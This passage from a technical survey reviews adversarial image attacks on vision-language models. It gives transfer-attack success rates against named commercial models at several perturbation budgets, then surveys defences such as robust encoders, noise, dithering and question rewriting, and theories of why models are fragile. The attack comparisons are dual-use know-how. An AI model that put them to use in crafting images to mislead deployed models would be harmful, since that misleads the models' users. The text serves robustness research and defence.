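| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 63% | 81.6% | 45.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53% | 67% | 80.9% | 67.6% | 22.3% |
| Grok | 57% | 72% | 85.7% | 45.2% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59% | 71% | 83.2% | 78.8% | 20.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25% | 67% | 79.7% | 57.5% | 10.3% |
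| Average | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% | 60.7% | 16.1% |

Halving the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 8/255 cut the attack's average success rate from 81.4% to 47.7%, and its success rate against Kimi from 79.7% to 25%. The models' scores on the questions dropped by almost three quarters on average, even though the attack had not used the questions.

Success also varied among the other 14 models, from 49.2% for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 to 95.5% for LLaVA v1.6, whose vision encoder is a version of CLIP. This fits the idea that an attack transfers best to encoders that resemble the surrogate, although nobody outside ByteDance knows why Seed resisted the attack better.

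*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested whether asking the target a few questions first would help an attacker. The method covers parts of the original picture and notes how a model's description changes, which shows where an alteration is likely to have the most effect. The attack succeeded in up to 93% of attempts against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when an open model supplied the descriptions, and in up to 97% when the target itself did. These are best results rather than averages, but they suggest that an attacker loses little by not querying the target beforehand.

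### What the judges count as success

After a successful attack, the model's answer can still include details from the original picture. When Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a butterfly to resemble a person asleep among cats, all the models described the bed and the cats. But when they altered a picture of a motorboat to resemble one of sheep, most models described sheep inside a vehicle, and some mentioned the Yamaha logo from the original. Qwen 3.5 called the scene surreal and digitally manipulated. The success rates include such mixed descriptions if the judge considers them similar enough to the target.

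The threshold for "similar enough" differs between studies. Zhao and colleagues count a score above 0.3 as a success. In the scoring guide that Nie and colleagues use, scores from 0.3 to 0.5 mean that two descriptions share a general theme but are "not highly similar". Raising the threshold lowers every success rate, and near the top of the scale many fall almost to zero.

Keywords written by people offer a way to check the judge. Zhao and colleagues report a 97% success rate against Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the model's answers contained at least half of the target's keywords in 88% of cases and all of them in 48%. The most lenient keyword rule, which requires only a quarter of the words, is too generous. Under that rule, an older attack that hardly ever worked still scored 13 to 18%, apparently because some words match by chance.

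The failed attacks show how often the judges mistake an unrelated description for a success. One old attack averaged 0.6% on the ten commercial models that Nie and colleagues tested. The weakest attacks in the main tests by Zhao and colleagues scored between 0 and 5%. False successes are therefore rare under either threshold and cannot account for success rates of 60% or more.

### Newer models and newer attacks

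Zhao and colleagues tested attacks from different years on models released in 2026, which shows how much the attacks have improved. All the figures are for changes of up to 16/255 on the same 100 image pairs. The first row gives the best result of three versions.

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (2023) | 2% | 3% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
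| SSA-CWA (2023), used on Bard | 11% | 12% | 17% | 26% | 10% |
| M-Attack (2025) | 40% | 40% | 85% | 95% | 88% |
| M-Attack-V2 (2026) | 60% | 61% | 97% | 98% | 95% |
| M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates | 73% | 75% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The attack once used on Bard still succeeds occasionally, even though success now requires the model to describe a particular picture, not just make a mistake. M-Attack had a success rate above 90% on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 98% on GPT-5, but only 40% on GPT-6 Astra. M-Attack-V2, from several of the same researchers, then raised the rate on GPT-6 Astra, though not to its earlier level.

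Only OpenAI's models are clearly becoming more robust over time. The next table shows M-Attack-V2's results across model generations, again at 16/255.

| Developer | Earlier model | Success | Later model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 99% | GPT-6 Astra | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 | 67% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% |

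Anthropic's newer model was much easier to fool than its older one. GPT-4o judged the earlier models' answers and GPT-6.1 Sol judged the later models' answers, so small differences between the two groups mean little. If the later judge was stricter about counting an attack as successful, that might explain part of OpenAI's improvement, but it would also mean that Claude's rise was larger than measured.

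OpenAI has not explained the change, which could equally come from a new encoder or a defence. In the last row of the earlier table, adding two open models of other kinds to the CLIP surrogates raised the success rate by 13 points on GPT-6 Astra and 14 on GPT-6.1 Sol. This suggests that a new encoder is at least part of the explanation, because better surrogates should have helped less if OpenAI had made its models resist small changes in general.

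Nie and colleagues found a similar pattern with other developers' models. Their own attack succeeded 70.6% of the time against Step 3.7, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, while M-Attack succeeded 17% of the time. Anyone who tested Step 3.7 with M-Attack alone would have thought the model fairly safe.

Transfer attacks can therefore show that a model is vulnerable, but their failure is poor evidence that it is robust. The white-box results on open encoders suggest that an attacker with GPT-6 Astra's weights would succeed far more than 60% of the time, unless OpenAI has trained the model against such attacks.

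The strongest results also depend on fairly large changes. At 4/255, no attack tested by Zhao and colleagues succeeded more than 20% of the time on Gemini 3.8 Flash or the three GPT-6 models in the study, but M-Attack-V2 still succeeded 57% of the time on Grok 4.7. At 8/255, its success rate rose to 98% on Grok, 69% on Gemini and between 44% and 51% on the GPT-6 models. An attacker who needs the change to be hard to see can therefore expect much better results on some commercial models than on others.

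Success rates also vary from run to run. Zhao and colleagues list both 76% and 58% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, at the same budget. A larger test with 1,000 pairs gave 61% for Luna, 97% for Grok 4.7 and 88% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, so the advantage of the newer attack is more certain than its exact size. Developers also update their models without notice, so later versions may behave differently.

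The attack also works on images other than everyday photographs. Zhao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so that models would describe unrelated pictures instead, and succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-4o and 83% on Claude 3.7. With satellite and aerial images, the rates were 93% and 73%.

### More reasoning does not help

Longer reasoning made some language models better at ignoring misleading instructions, and OpenAI's tests in early 2025 found that it also helped slightly against altered images. Nie and colleagues later tested transferred images on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. More reasoning did not consistently lower the attack success rate on either model. On GPT-5.5, the rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high effort.

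In one example, GPT-5.5 resisted an altered picture when it answered directly, but described the attacker's target after reasoning about the same picture. This could happen if the model uses its extra reasoning to build a consistent story from false visual information. But a six-point difference in a test with 100 pictures could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that reasoning does harm.

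Zhao and colleagues found equally little effect on GPT-5. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 100% of the time at low reasoning effort, 96% at medium and 99% at high. The older M-Attack's success rate fell slightly, from 98% to 96% and then 93%.

The likely cause is that the vision encoder produces its embeddings before the language model reasons from them, so more reasoning in words does not change the embeddings.

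M-Attack-V2 succeeded on OpenAI's o3 98% of the time, even though o3 can also inspect a picture while it reasons, for example by zooming in on part of it. This gives the encoder a new view, which might have exposed the attack. In one case, o3 marked the centre of the picture as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but its final answer still came close to describing the attacker's target.

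## From 2023: defences for vision-language models

Most attacks on vision-language models corrupt the embeddings that the vision encoder passes to the language model. Some defenders retrain the encoder so that a small change to a picture no longer moves its embedding far. Others leave the model unchanged and alter the picture, or the question about it, before the model answers. Researchers usually test these defences on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that joins a CLIP encoder to a language model with 7 or 13 billion weights.

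### Retraining CLIP's image encoder

Most research groups lack the computing power to train a large vision-language model from scratch on adversarial images, so they began by fine-tuning an existing CLIP encoder, which means training it a little further. The best-known methods are TeCoA, from 2022, and FARE, from 2024. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both and proposes a successor.

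TeCoA changes the weights θ of the image encoder F and keeps CLIP's text encoder T fixed. It uses ImageNet photographs with their labels, and a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each of the K classes. With t₁ to t_K for these phrases, it looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of the average, over all (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( cos(F_θ(x + δ), T(t₁)), …, cos(F_θ(x + δ), T(t_K)); y ) ]

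The attacker alters the picture to move its embedding away from the phrase for its correct class, and the defender trains the model to move it back. This is the formula of Mądry and colleagues, with the picture's similarity to each class name used as the classifier's score for that class.

FARE needs no labels or phrases. It keeps a frozen copy F₀ of the original image encoder and solves

min over θ of the average, over all x, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖F_θ(x + δ) − F₀(x)‖² ]

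The new encoder must give an attacked picture nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. A developer can therefore simply replace the original encoder with the new one, and a language model that has learned to use CLIP's embeddings will work with it straight away. Croce and colleagues used these two methods in their experiments on picture similarity.

Wang and colleagues argue that training on class names, as TeCoA does, is too narrow for tasks such as describing a scene, so its robustness is largely confined to classification. FARE carries over better to other tasks but gives only limited protection. In one of their examples, an attacked picture shows a crane lifting a slab of concrete. LLaVA described a man on a lawn mower with the original encoder, and a giraffe with either TeCoA's or FARE's. Their method keeps FARE's distance loss and adds a second loss, which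 pulls the attacked picture towards its full caption and away from the most similar wrong caption. With the resulting encoder, LLaVA correctly described the crane, and they report better robustness than earlier methods in classification, captioning and question answering.

### Encoders that learned from attacked web pictures

FARE ties the new encoder to an older one trained only on clean images. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested encoders without this tie. They built LLaVA around several encoders that the AdvXL project had adversarially trained on web images.

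LLaVA's usual training has two stages. The first trains a small connecting layer to convert the encoder's embeddings into inputs for the language model. The second trains the connecting layer and the language model together to follow instructions about pictures. The encoder's weights stay fixed in both stages, so the rest of the model adapts to whatever embeddings the encoder produces.

Malik and colleagues scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how many words and short phrases a caption shares with several captions that people wrote for the same picture. Phrases that are rare in other captions count for more. A caption that shares nothing with the human-written ones scores 0, and good captions can score above 100. The attacks were white-box, ran through the whole model, and made changes of up to 8/255. The weaker attack took 100 steps and aimed at a single reference caption or answer.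 The stronger attack used several references and attacked the most resistant pictures again. The table gives averages over two caption collections and four question collections.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions: unaltered | Weaker attack | Stronger attack | Answers: unaltered | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, standard training | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
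| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL, web pictures then ImageNet | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| AdvXL, web pictures only | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |

Under the stronger attack, the encoder in the last row beat FARE by 28.5 CIDEr points on captions and 11.7 percentage points on questions. It has the same size and design as the standard CLIP encoder in the first row, so its robustness comes from its training. It also lost little performance on unaltered pictures. Even so, the stronger attack halved the share of questions LLaVA got right.

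Malik and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. AdvXL was trained on adversarial images together with their captions, which suits a model that has to describe images, and its training did not force its embeddings to stay close to CLIP's. The comparison with FARE cannot separate the effects of these two differences from the effect of AdvXL's much larger set of training images. The ImageNet-only encoder is no better as a control, because it is smaller and was trained on less data, as well as without captions.

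One larger size of AdvXL allows a cleaner comparison, because it was tested with and without the final ImageNet stage. Under the stronger attack, it scored 44.2 on captions without that stage and 32.9 with it. The ImageNet stage also halved accuracy on questions about text in unaltered pictures, from 42.3% to 21.0%. When an encoder learns to sort pictures into a thousand classes, it seems to lose much of what a vision-language model needs, even when the training makes it robust.

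Building a vision-language model is an expensive way to find out whether an encoder is suitable, so Malik and colleagues first fitted a linear map from each robust encoder's embeddings to CLIP's. They then tested how well the mapped embeddings matched attacked images with class names. AdvXL did well and the ImageNet-only encoders did badly, as they later did inside LLaVA.

### Adversarial training of the whole model

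The next experiment used three steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 to attack images through the full model during instruction tuning. With three attack steps, each update takes roughly four times as much compute as an ordinary one.

This training made the LLaVA model with a standard CLIP encoder worse on unaltered pictures and less robust to attack. On unaltered pictures, the caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and accuracy on questions fell from 54.6% to 36.6%. Under the weaker attack at 8/255, the caption score fell from 5.1 to 1.8 and accuracy from 12.5% to 5.9%. The stronger attack reduced both to zero.

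The same training helped the version of LLaVA that uses the web-trained AdvXL encoder. Under the stronger attack, its caption score rose by 1.9 points to 43.5, and its accuracy on questions rose by 4.3 percentage points to 30.2%. On unaltered pictures, the caption score fell by 4.0 points and accuracy on questions by 2.5 percentage points. The caption gain could be chance, since each collection supplied only 500 pictures, but the gain on questions is more convincing.

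Malik and colleagues conclude that robust visual features must come first. If a small change to a picture can move its embedding almost anywhere, the embedding no longer contains the information the language model needs to answer correctly. Training then penalizes the language model for errors it cannot avoid, which can damage the connection it had already learned between pictures and words.

Their conclusion is slightly too broad, because CLIP's weights stayed fixed in these runs. The experiment shows only that the rest of the model cannot make up for a fragile encoder. Adversarial training can still help an encoder that starts out fragile, since TeCoA and FARE both improve such an encoder by changing its weights.

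However, when Malik and colleagues also updated the weights of AdvXL, an already robust encoder, during the instruction stage, the caption score under the stronger attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. This brief training against three-step attacks apparently undid some of the benefit of the much longer training on web pictures.

### A robust encoder beside an ordinary one

Some vision-language models use several encoders at once, so pairing CLIP with AdvXL might combine CLIP's accuracy with AdvXL's robustness. Malik and colleagues also tested this pairing. Each score below is the average of two captioning tests and one test of reading text, with the weaker attack at 8/255.

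| Encoders | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.5 | 6.7 |
| AdvXL | 66.6 | 43.5 |
| Both | 85.5 | 8.0 |

The combination was as accurate as CLIP on unaltered pictures and almost as vulnerable to adversarial attack. The language model had learned to rely on CLIP's embeddings, so an attacker only had to corrupt those.

Attacks built on one of these encoders often had no effect on another. Images that cut the caption score of the CLIP-based LLaVA to 2 left the AdvXL-based one at its normal score of 110, although both used the same language model. This supports the view that attacks transfer when encoders resemble each other. It also means that testing a robust encoder only with attacks transferred from CLIP overstates its robustness.

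### Adding noise before the model looks

Unlike retraining, adding random noise to each picture requires neither access to the weights nor much computing power. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, noise raised the ordinary LLaVA's scores under the stronger attack from near zero to about the level of the models with robust encoders, and barely affected its answers about unaltered pictures.

Their explanation is that noise shifts the embedding of a clean picture only slightly, but shifts that of an attacked picture a long way, mostly back towards the original. Without noise, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an attacked picture and its clean original was 0.53. With enough noise, it rose to 0.71. In the model with a robust encoder and adversarial training, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so adding noise could do little to increase it.

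Noise also helped when the attacker knew about it and averaged the gradients over many noisy copies, the method Athalye and colleagues used in 2018 to defeat random resizing. But Malik and colleagues state that the protection does not extend to fully white-box attackers who adapt to the defence. The recovery from near zero is therefore good evidence that noise protects against images prepared for an unprotected model, but weak evidence that it protects against other attacks.

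Warning the model that a picture might be manipulated, or adding random text to the prompt, helped much less, with only marginal gains under the stronger attack.

### Dithering and blurring

*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) disrupts attacks on public encoders with dithering, an old printing technique for showing a picture with very few colours. The program goes through the picture pixel by pixel, rounding each colour value to the nearest of K levels and passing the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels it has not yet reached. This keeps average brightness about right.

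With three levels, the permitted values are 0, 127.5 and 255. Dithering rounds a value of 100 up to 127.5, then compensates by darkening the neighbouring pixels by a total of 27.5 before rounding them too. If an attacker had raised the original value to 103, it would still become 127.5, but the neighbours would be darkened by a total of 24.5. Dithering therefore scatters the attacker's change over nearby pixels, where it no longer forms the pattern the attacker designed, and a blur can then smooth much of it away.

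The defence works poorly with too few or too many levels. With two levels and no blur, the small version of DINOv2 classified only 27.5% of unaltered photographs correctly. With twenty, the attack remained almost as effective as before. The table shows accuracy for the same encoder with changes of up to 3/255. The strong attack averages its gradients over randomly resized, rotated and noisy versions of the picture, so that its changes still work after processing. The last column gives the lowest accuracy when the attacker also took the rounding into account.

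| Treatment of the picture | Unaltered | PGD | Strong attack | Strong attack, defence known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | – |
| JPEG compression | 94.6% | 52.7% | 2.8% | – |
| Heavy cleaning with a diffusion model | 80.6% | 79.4% | 79.4% | – |
| Blur | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Dithering, three levels | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Dithering and blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% | 77.3% |

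Dithering with blur protected about as well as the diffusion model and did much less damage to unaltered pictures, but most of the benefit came from the blur. Adding dithering to the blur gained less than half a point against plain PGD and about ten points against the strong attack.

The 77.3% accuracy probably overstates how well the defence works. The informed attacker rounded the picture to between 3 and 15 levels during the attack and calculated slopes as if the rounding had not happened. When the attacker rounded to three levels, the number the defence uses, half the time, accuracy was 81.0%, higher than the 79.6% under an attacker who knew nothing about the defence. Rounding at every step made the attack so weak that even the undefended model got 91.6% right. Knowing more about the defence should not make an attacker less effective, so these results suggest that the attack was poorly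 tuned. The attack as described also does not imitate the blur, although an attacker could calculate the blur's slopes exactly. Athalye and colleagues used the same approximate slopes to break a defence that rounded colours to fewer levels, so a better-tuned attack might lower accuracy much further here too.

Larger encoders benefited more from dithering. In a test of finding photographs of the same building, three sizes of DINOv2 without a defence all scored below 1.6 out of 100 under attack. With three-level dithering and no blur, they scored 72.0, 82.8 and 88.9, from smallest to largest, under the strong attack, and the largest lost almost nothing on unaltered pictures. Size helped the encoders cope with the damage that dithering does, but did not protect them on its own. The attacker in this test did not know about the defence.

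That was also true of the tests on PaliGemma, a vision-language model. On questions whose answers were neither numbers nor yes or no, the strong attack lowered accuracy from 77.1% to 32.7%. Three-level dithering raised it to 62.2%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 69.2%.

### Asking the question in several ways

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) changes the question and leaves the picture as it is. A separate language model, which never sees the picture, rewrites the question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions, each about a single visual fact. The vision-language model answers all fifteen. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote among the five results decides the final answer. In one example, an attack made LLaVA choose "jeans" over "T-shirt" as the main object in a picture. Asking separately about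 the region of the picture and the type of garment restored the answer "T-shirt".

The table gives accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA under PGD with a budget of 2/255. The attacker did not take the inference-time defences into account. The objects come from ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated pictures of familiar things in unusual settings.

| Defence | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked | Objects, unaltered | Objects, attacked |
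|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 24.8% |
| TeCoA | 78.7% | 68.9% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| FARE | 82.8% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 51.1% |
| JPEG compression | – | 68% | – | 51% |
| Random changes to the picture | – | 70% | – | 55% |
| PDA | 87.1% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 57.0% |
| PDA with random changes | – | 80% | – | 67% |

PDA matched or beat the retrained encoders here without losing accuracy on unaltered pictures. But FARE did better on captions, and on objects with the larger LLaVA. Random changes to the picture achieved most of PDA's benefit on their own, without an extra language model.

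Xu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method and averaged their gradients over many rewritten or divided questions. Accuracy on questions stayed between 70 and 74%. Several details suggest that these attacks were weak:

- An attacker who allowed for both the rewriting and the division left accuracy at 74%, higher than attackers who allowed for only one of them (72% and 70%).
- Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered the defended model's accuracy only from 75% to 72%.
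- At 8/255, PGD still left the undefended model at 39%. In the experiments of Malik and colleagues, which used the same kind of model and the same collection of questions, the stronger attack at that budget left nothing.

The method helped much less against attacks prepared on other models. In three such tests on LLaVA, it raised accuracy by only two to five percentage points. This is probably because PGD on the whole model tunes the picture to one question, so rewording the question disrupts the attack. An attack on the encoder's embedding doesn't depend on the question, so rewording cannot remove it.

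Asking fifteen questions also slows the model, and on the larger LLaVA the full method took 15.5 seconds per picture, compared with 4.5 seconds without it. A simpler version that only rewrites the question and takes a vote took 5.5 seconds. On the smaller LLaVA, this simpler version kept the whole benefit on objects but less than two-thirds of it on questions.

### Commercial models

Outsiders can add a test-time defence to a commercial model, because the defence only has to send the model altered pictures or extra questions. Xu and colleagues used LLaVA to make adversarial pictures, then tested three commercial models on them with and without PDA.

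| Model | Objects, no defence | Objects, PDA | Questions, no defence | Questions, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 76% | 81% | 90% |
| Claude | 61% | 70% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini | 67% | 72% | 76% | 86% |

These figures lack a comparison with unaltered pictures. On LLaVA, PDA raised accuracy on unaltered objects by 13 points, more than any gain in this table. PDA may simply have made the commercial models answer more carefully, whether or not the attack had affected them.

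The attacks in these defence studies are also mild by the standard of recent attacks on commercial models. PDA's main tests used perturbations of 2/255 and the dithering tests used 3/255, whereas Zhao and colleagues used 16/255 for their main results. Malik and colleagues tried one transfer attack at 16/255, which researchers had previously used against Bard. On 100 pictures, LLaVA named the main object 10 to 12 percentage points more often with a web-trained AdvXL encoder than with the next-best robust encoder. Experiments like these can't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google already train their encoders on attacked pictures.

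## Explanations of why standard training leaves models vulnerable

Encoders of the same size and design can be fragile or fairly robust, depending on their training. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that standard training never requires a model to resist attack. That explains why a model might be fragile, but not why nearly every model is. Researchers have since proposed many explanations.

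### Linearity and its critics

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity, which lets thousands of tiny input changes add up to a large change in the output. Their best evidence was that a one-step attack, which treats the network as if it were linear, fooled many kinds of model. The attack also raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier on MNIST to 99.9%.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that a picture with more pixels also has a larger score. In the worked example with a linear score, an aligned change had 49 times as much effect on the larger picture. But if the picture's own score also grows 49-fold, the attacker still needs changes of just over 4/255. Random noise does become relatively weaker in larger pictures, so that part of the argument still holds.

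To test the objection, they enlarged MNIST pictures of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. In both cases, fooling the classifier on 99% of digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. These changes were easy to see and resembled an average 3 minus an average 7, unlike the faint, noise-like patterns that fool deep networks.

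Tanay and Griffin also showed that linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples. They built a task in which a linear classifier has none. The left half of every picture is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to use only the right half, so an attacker can change its answer only by visibly changing the shade of that half.

"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" proposes that adversarial examples arise because the boundary between classes is tilted. Photographs occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. Training makes the boundary separate the classes within that part, but hardly constrains its angle elsewhere. If the boundary runs close alongside the photographs, a small change to a photograph's pixel values can move it across the boundary, and the model then misclassifies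 it.

Later tests of linearity as an explanation gave mixed results. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided the input space into regions in which a network is exactly linear. A picture and its attacked copy lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. However, *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) listed linearity among the major causes after controlled experiments. Linearity explains well how small changes can add up, but not which models and tasks are vulnerable or how small the changes can be.

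### High dimensions and the need for more data

Several papers from 2018 argued that adversarial examples are unavoidable in spaces with very many dimensions, where almost every point lies close to any region of reasonable size. Suppose that data follow a bell curve in d dimensions, scaled so that a typical point is at distance 1 from the centre, and that a classifier errs on a share q of them. A standard inequality for such data then gives

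average distance to the nearest error ≤ √(2 · ln(2/q) / d)

With an error rate of 1%, the average distance to the nearest error is at most 0.059 in 3,072 dimensions and at most 0.008 in 150,528 dimensions. A classifier can thus be right 99% of the time and still have an error very close to almost every input.

The assumption about the data is weak because photographs of one kind of object vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. With 20 dimensions instead of 3,072, the limit rises to 0.73, which is easily high enough to allow a robust classifier. Adversarial training also makes networks much more robust on the same photographs, so the number of pixels cannot fully explain adversarial examples.

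Another theory from 2018 is that robustness requires more training data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) describes the theory's main result, that for data drawn from a mixture of bell-shaped clouds, learning to classify robustly can take about √d times as many examples as learning to classify accurately, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so if accuracy took 50,000 pictures, robustness could take about 2.8 million.

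The success of synthetic images in adversarial training fits this theory. But the theorem only gives the minimum amount of data needed for robustness, and doesn't guarantee that more data will make a model robust. CLIP and DINOv2 are fragile despite their huge training sets.

### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that fragile models have learned something true about their data. They define a feature f as any number that one can calculate from a picture, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and each feature scaled to have an average of zero, a feature is useful if

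average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if

average of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is fragile if an attacker can reverse this relationship with changes within the allowed size limit. Standard training teaches a model to use any feature that helps predict the label, so the model can rely on a faint texture that people never notice as much as on ears or a tail.

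Their main experiment tests whether fragile features alone are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original pictures.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always replacing "dog" with "cat".
3. Alter the picture slightly until the classifier gives that wrong answer.
4. Relabel the altered picture with the wrong class. To a person, the new dataset is simply mislabelled.
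5. Train a new network on the relabelled pictures by standard training.
6. Test the new network on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

The table gives the accuracy in the last step. The right-hand column is for a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
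| Altered pictures, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result for the fixed rule, 43.7%, is lower but more convincing. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, and a network that had learned the visible shapes would call every test dog a cat and get almost everything wrong. The network must therefore have learned from the attacker's faint changes, and those changes must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class.

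In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the training pictures. For each picture, they started from an unrelated one and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented the two in nearly the same way. A new network trained on these altered pictures by standard methods was accurate on ordinary test pictures and fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network to make the pictures instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Changing the training data can therefore make a network more robust even when the training method stays the same.

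The theory could also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since different networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled pictures. The types that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original attacks.

The main objection is that some adversarial examples are unrelated to useful features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed attacks that did not transfer and from which a new network could not learn. This result limits their theory, and they accept that fragile features need not be the only cause. They also cite Gabriel Goh, who found that visible features explain a small part of the accuracy when labels are random. His finding does not affect the results with labels assigned by a fixed rule, where visible features point to the wrong answer.

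### The law of robustness

Small networks may be unable to fit their training data without becoming fragile. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured fragility by a network's steepest slope, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. For n training examples with d input values each and a network with p weights, they proved that

steepest slope ≥ roughly √(n · d / p)

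This leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor for how closely the network fits the data. Keeping the slope near 1 takes about n · d weights, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. With only 50,000 weights, one for each picture, the slope would have to be at least about 55.

The proof first bounds the chance that a function with steepest slope L fits n random labels. Such a function has nearly the same value almost everywhere on high-dimensional data, so this chance is at most about exp(−n · d / L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about n · d / L² for one of them to fit the labels. Conversely, n · (d + 1) weights are enough, because a model can store every training picture with its label and use each one to determine the answer for nearby inputs.

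The theorem assumes that the data are distributed roughly like a bell curve or a mixture of bell curves, the labels are partly random, and the network fits the labels more closely than this randomness should allow. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* relaxes some of these conditions. The version in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) has explicit constants, one of which divides the lower bound by 512. The law is therefore a better guide to how the required network size grows than to the exact size needed for a given dataset.

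The right value of d is also unclear, because pictures vary in fewer ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke assumed between 15 and 150 effective dimensions for MNIST, which gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million weights. In the adversarial training experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped to about 90% at 200,000 weights and reached 95% at 3 million, so the estimate is too high but not absurd.

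Bubeck and Sellke suggested that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion weights, at a time when the largest robust networks had at most about a billion. They called this reasoning highly speculative. They also cited an estimate that ImageNet has only 40 effective dimensions, which would reduce the requirement to about 560 million weights, a size that robust networks had already reached.

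Most importantly, the law gives a necessary condition for smoothness, not a sufficient one. A network with enough weights can be smooth, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce a smooth one. For example, the largest DINOv2 encoder has a billion weights and is still fragile.

### Proofs that training can choose a fragile network

When many settings of the weights fit the training data, gradient descent tends to prefer some over others. Mathematicians call this tendency implicit bias. For two-layer networks and common losses, earlier work had shown that long training leads towards a solution of

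minimize ‖θ‖² subject to y_i · f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example

or at least towards a point that satisfies the usual first-order conditions for one. Here f is the network's output and θ its weights. The network thus classifies every example with a clear margin while keeping its weights small.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this preference can make networks fragile. They considered m training examples that point in nearly perpendicular directions, each at distance √d from the origin. A robust network for these data is easy to build by giving each example its own neuron, which stays inactive for all the others. To fool this network, an attacker must change the input by an amount proportional to √d.

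Gradient descent instead reaches a network that an attacker can fool with a change of about √(d/m), where d is the number of dimensions and m is the number of training examples. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 examples, that is 10 instead of 100, ignoring constants. A single pattern, made by adding up the examples of one class and subtracting those of the other, fools the network on every training example, and making the network wider does not help.

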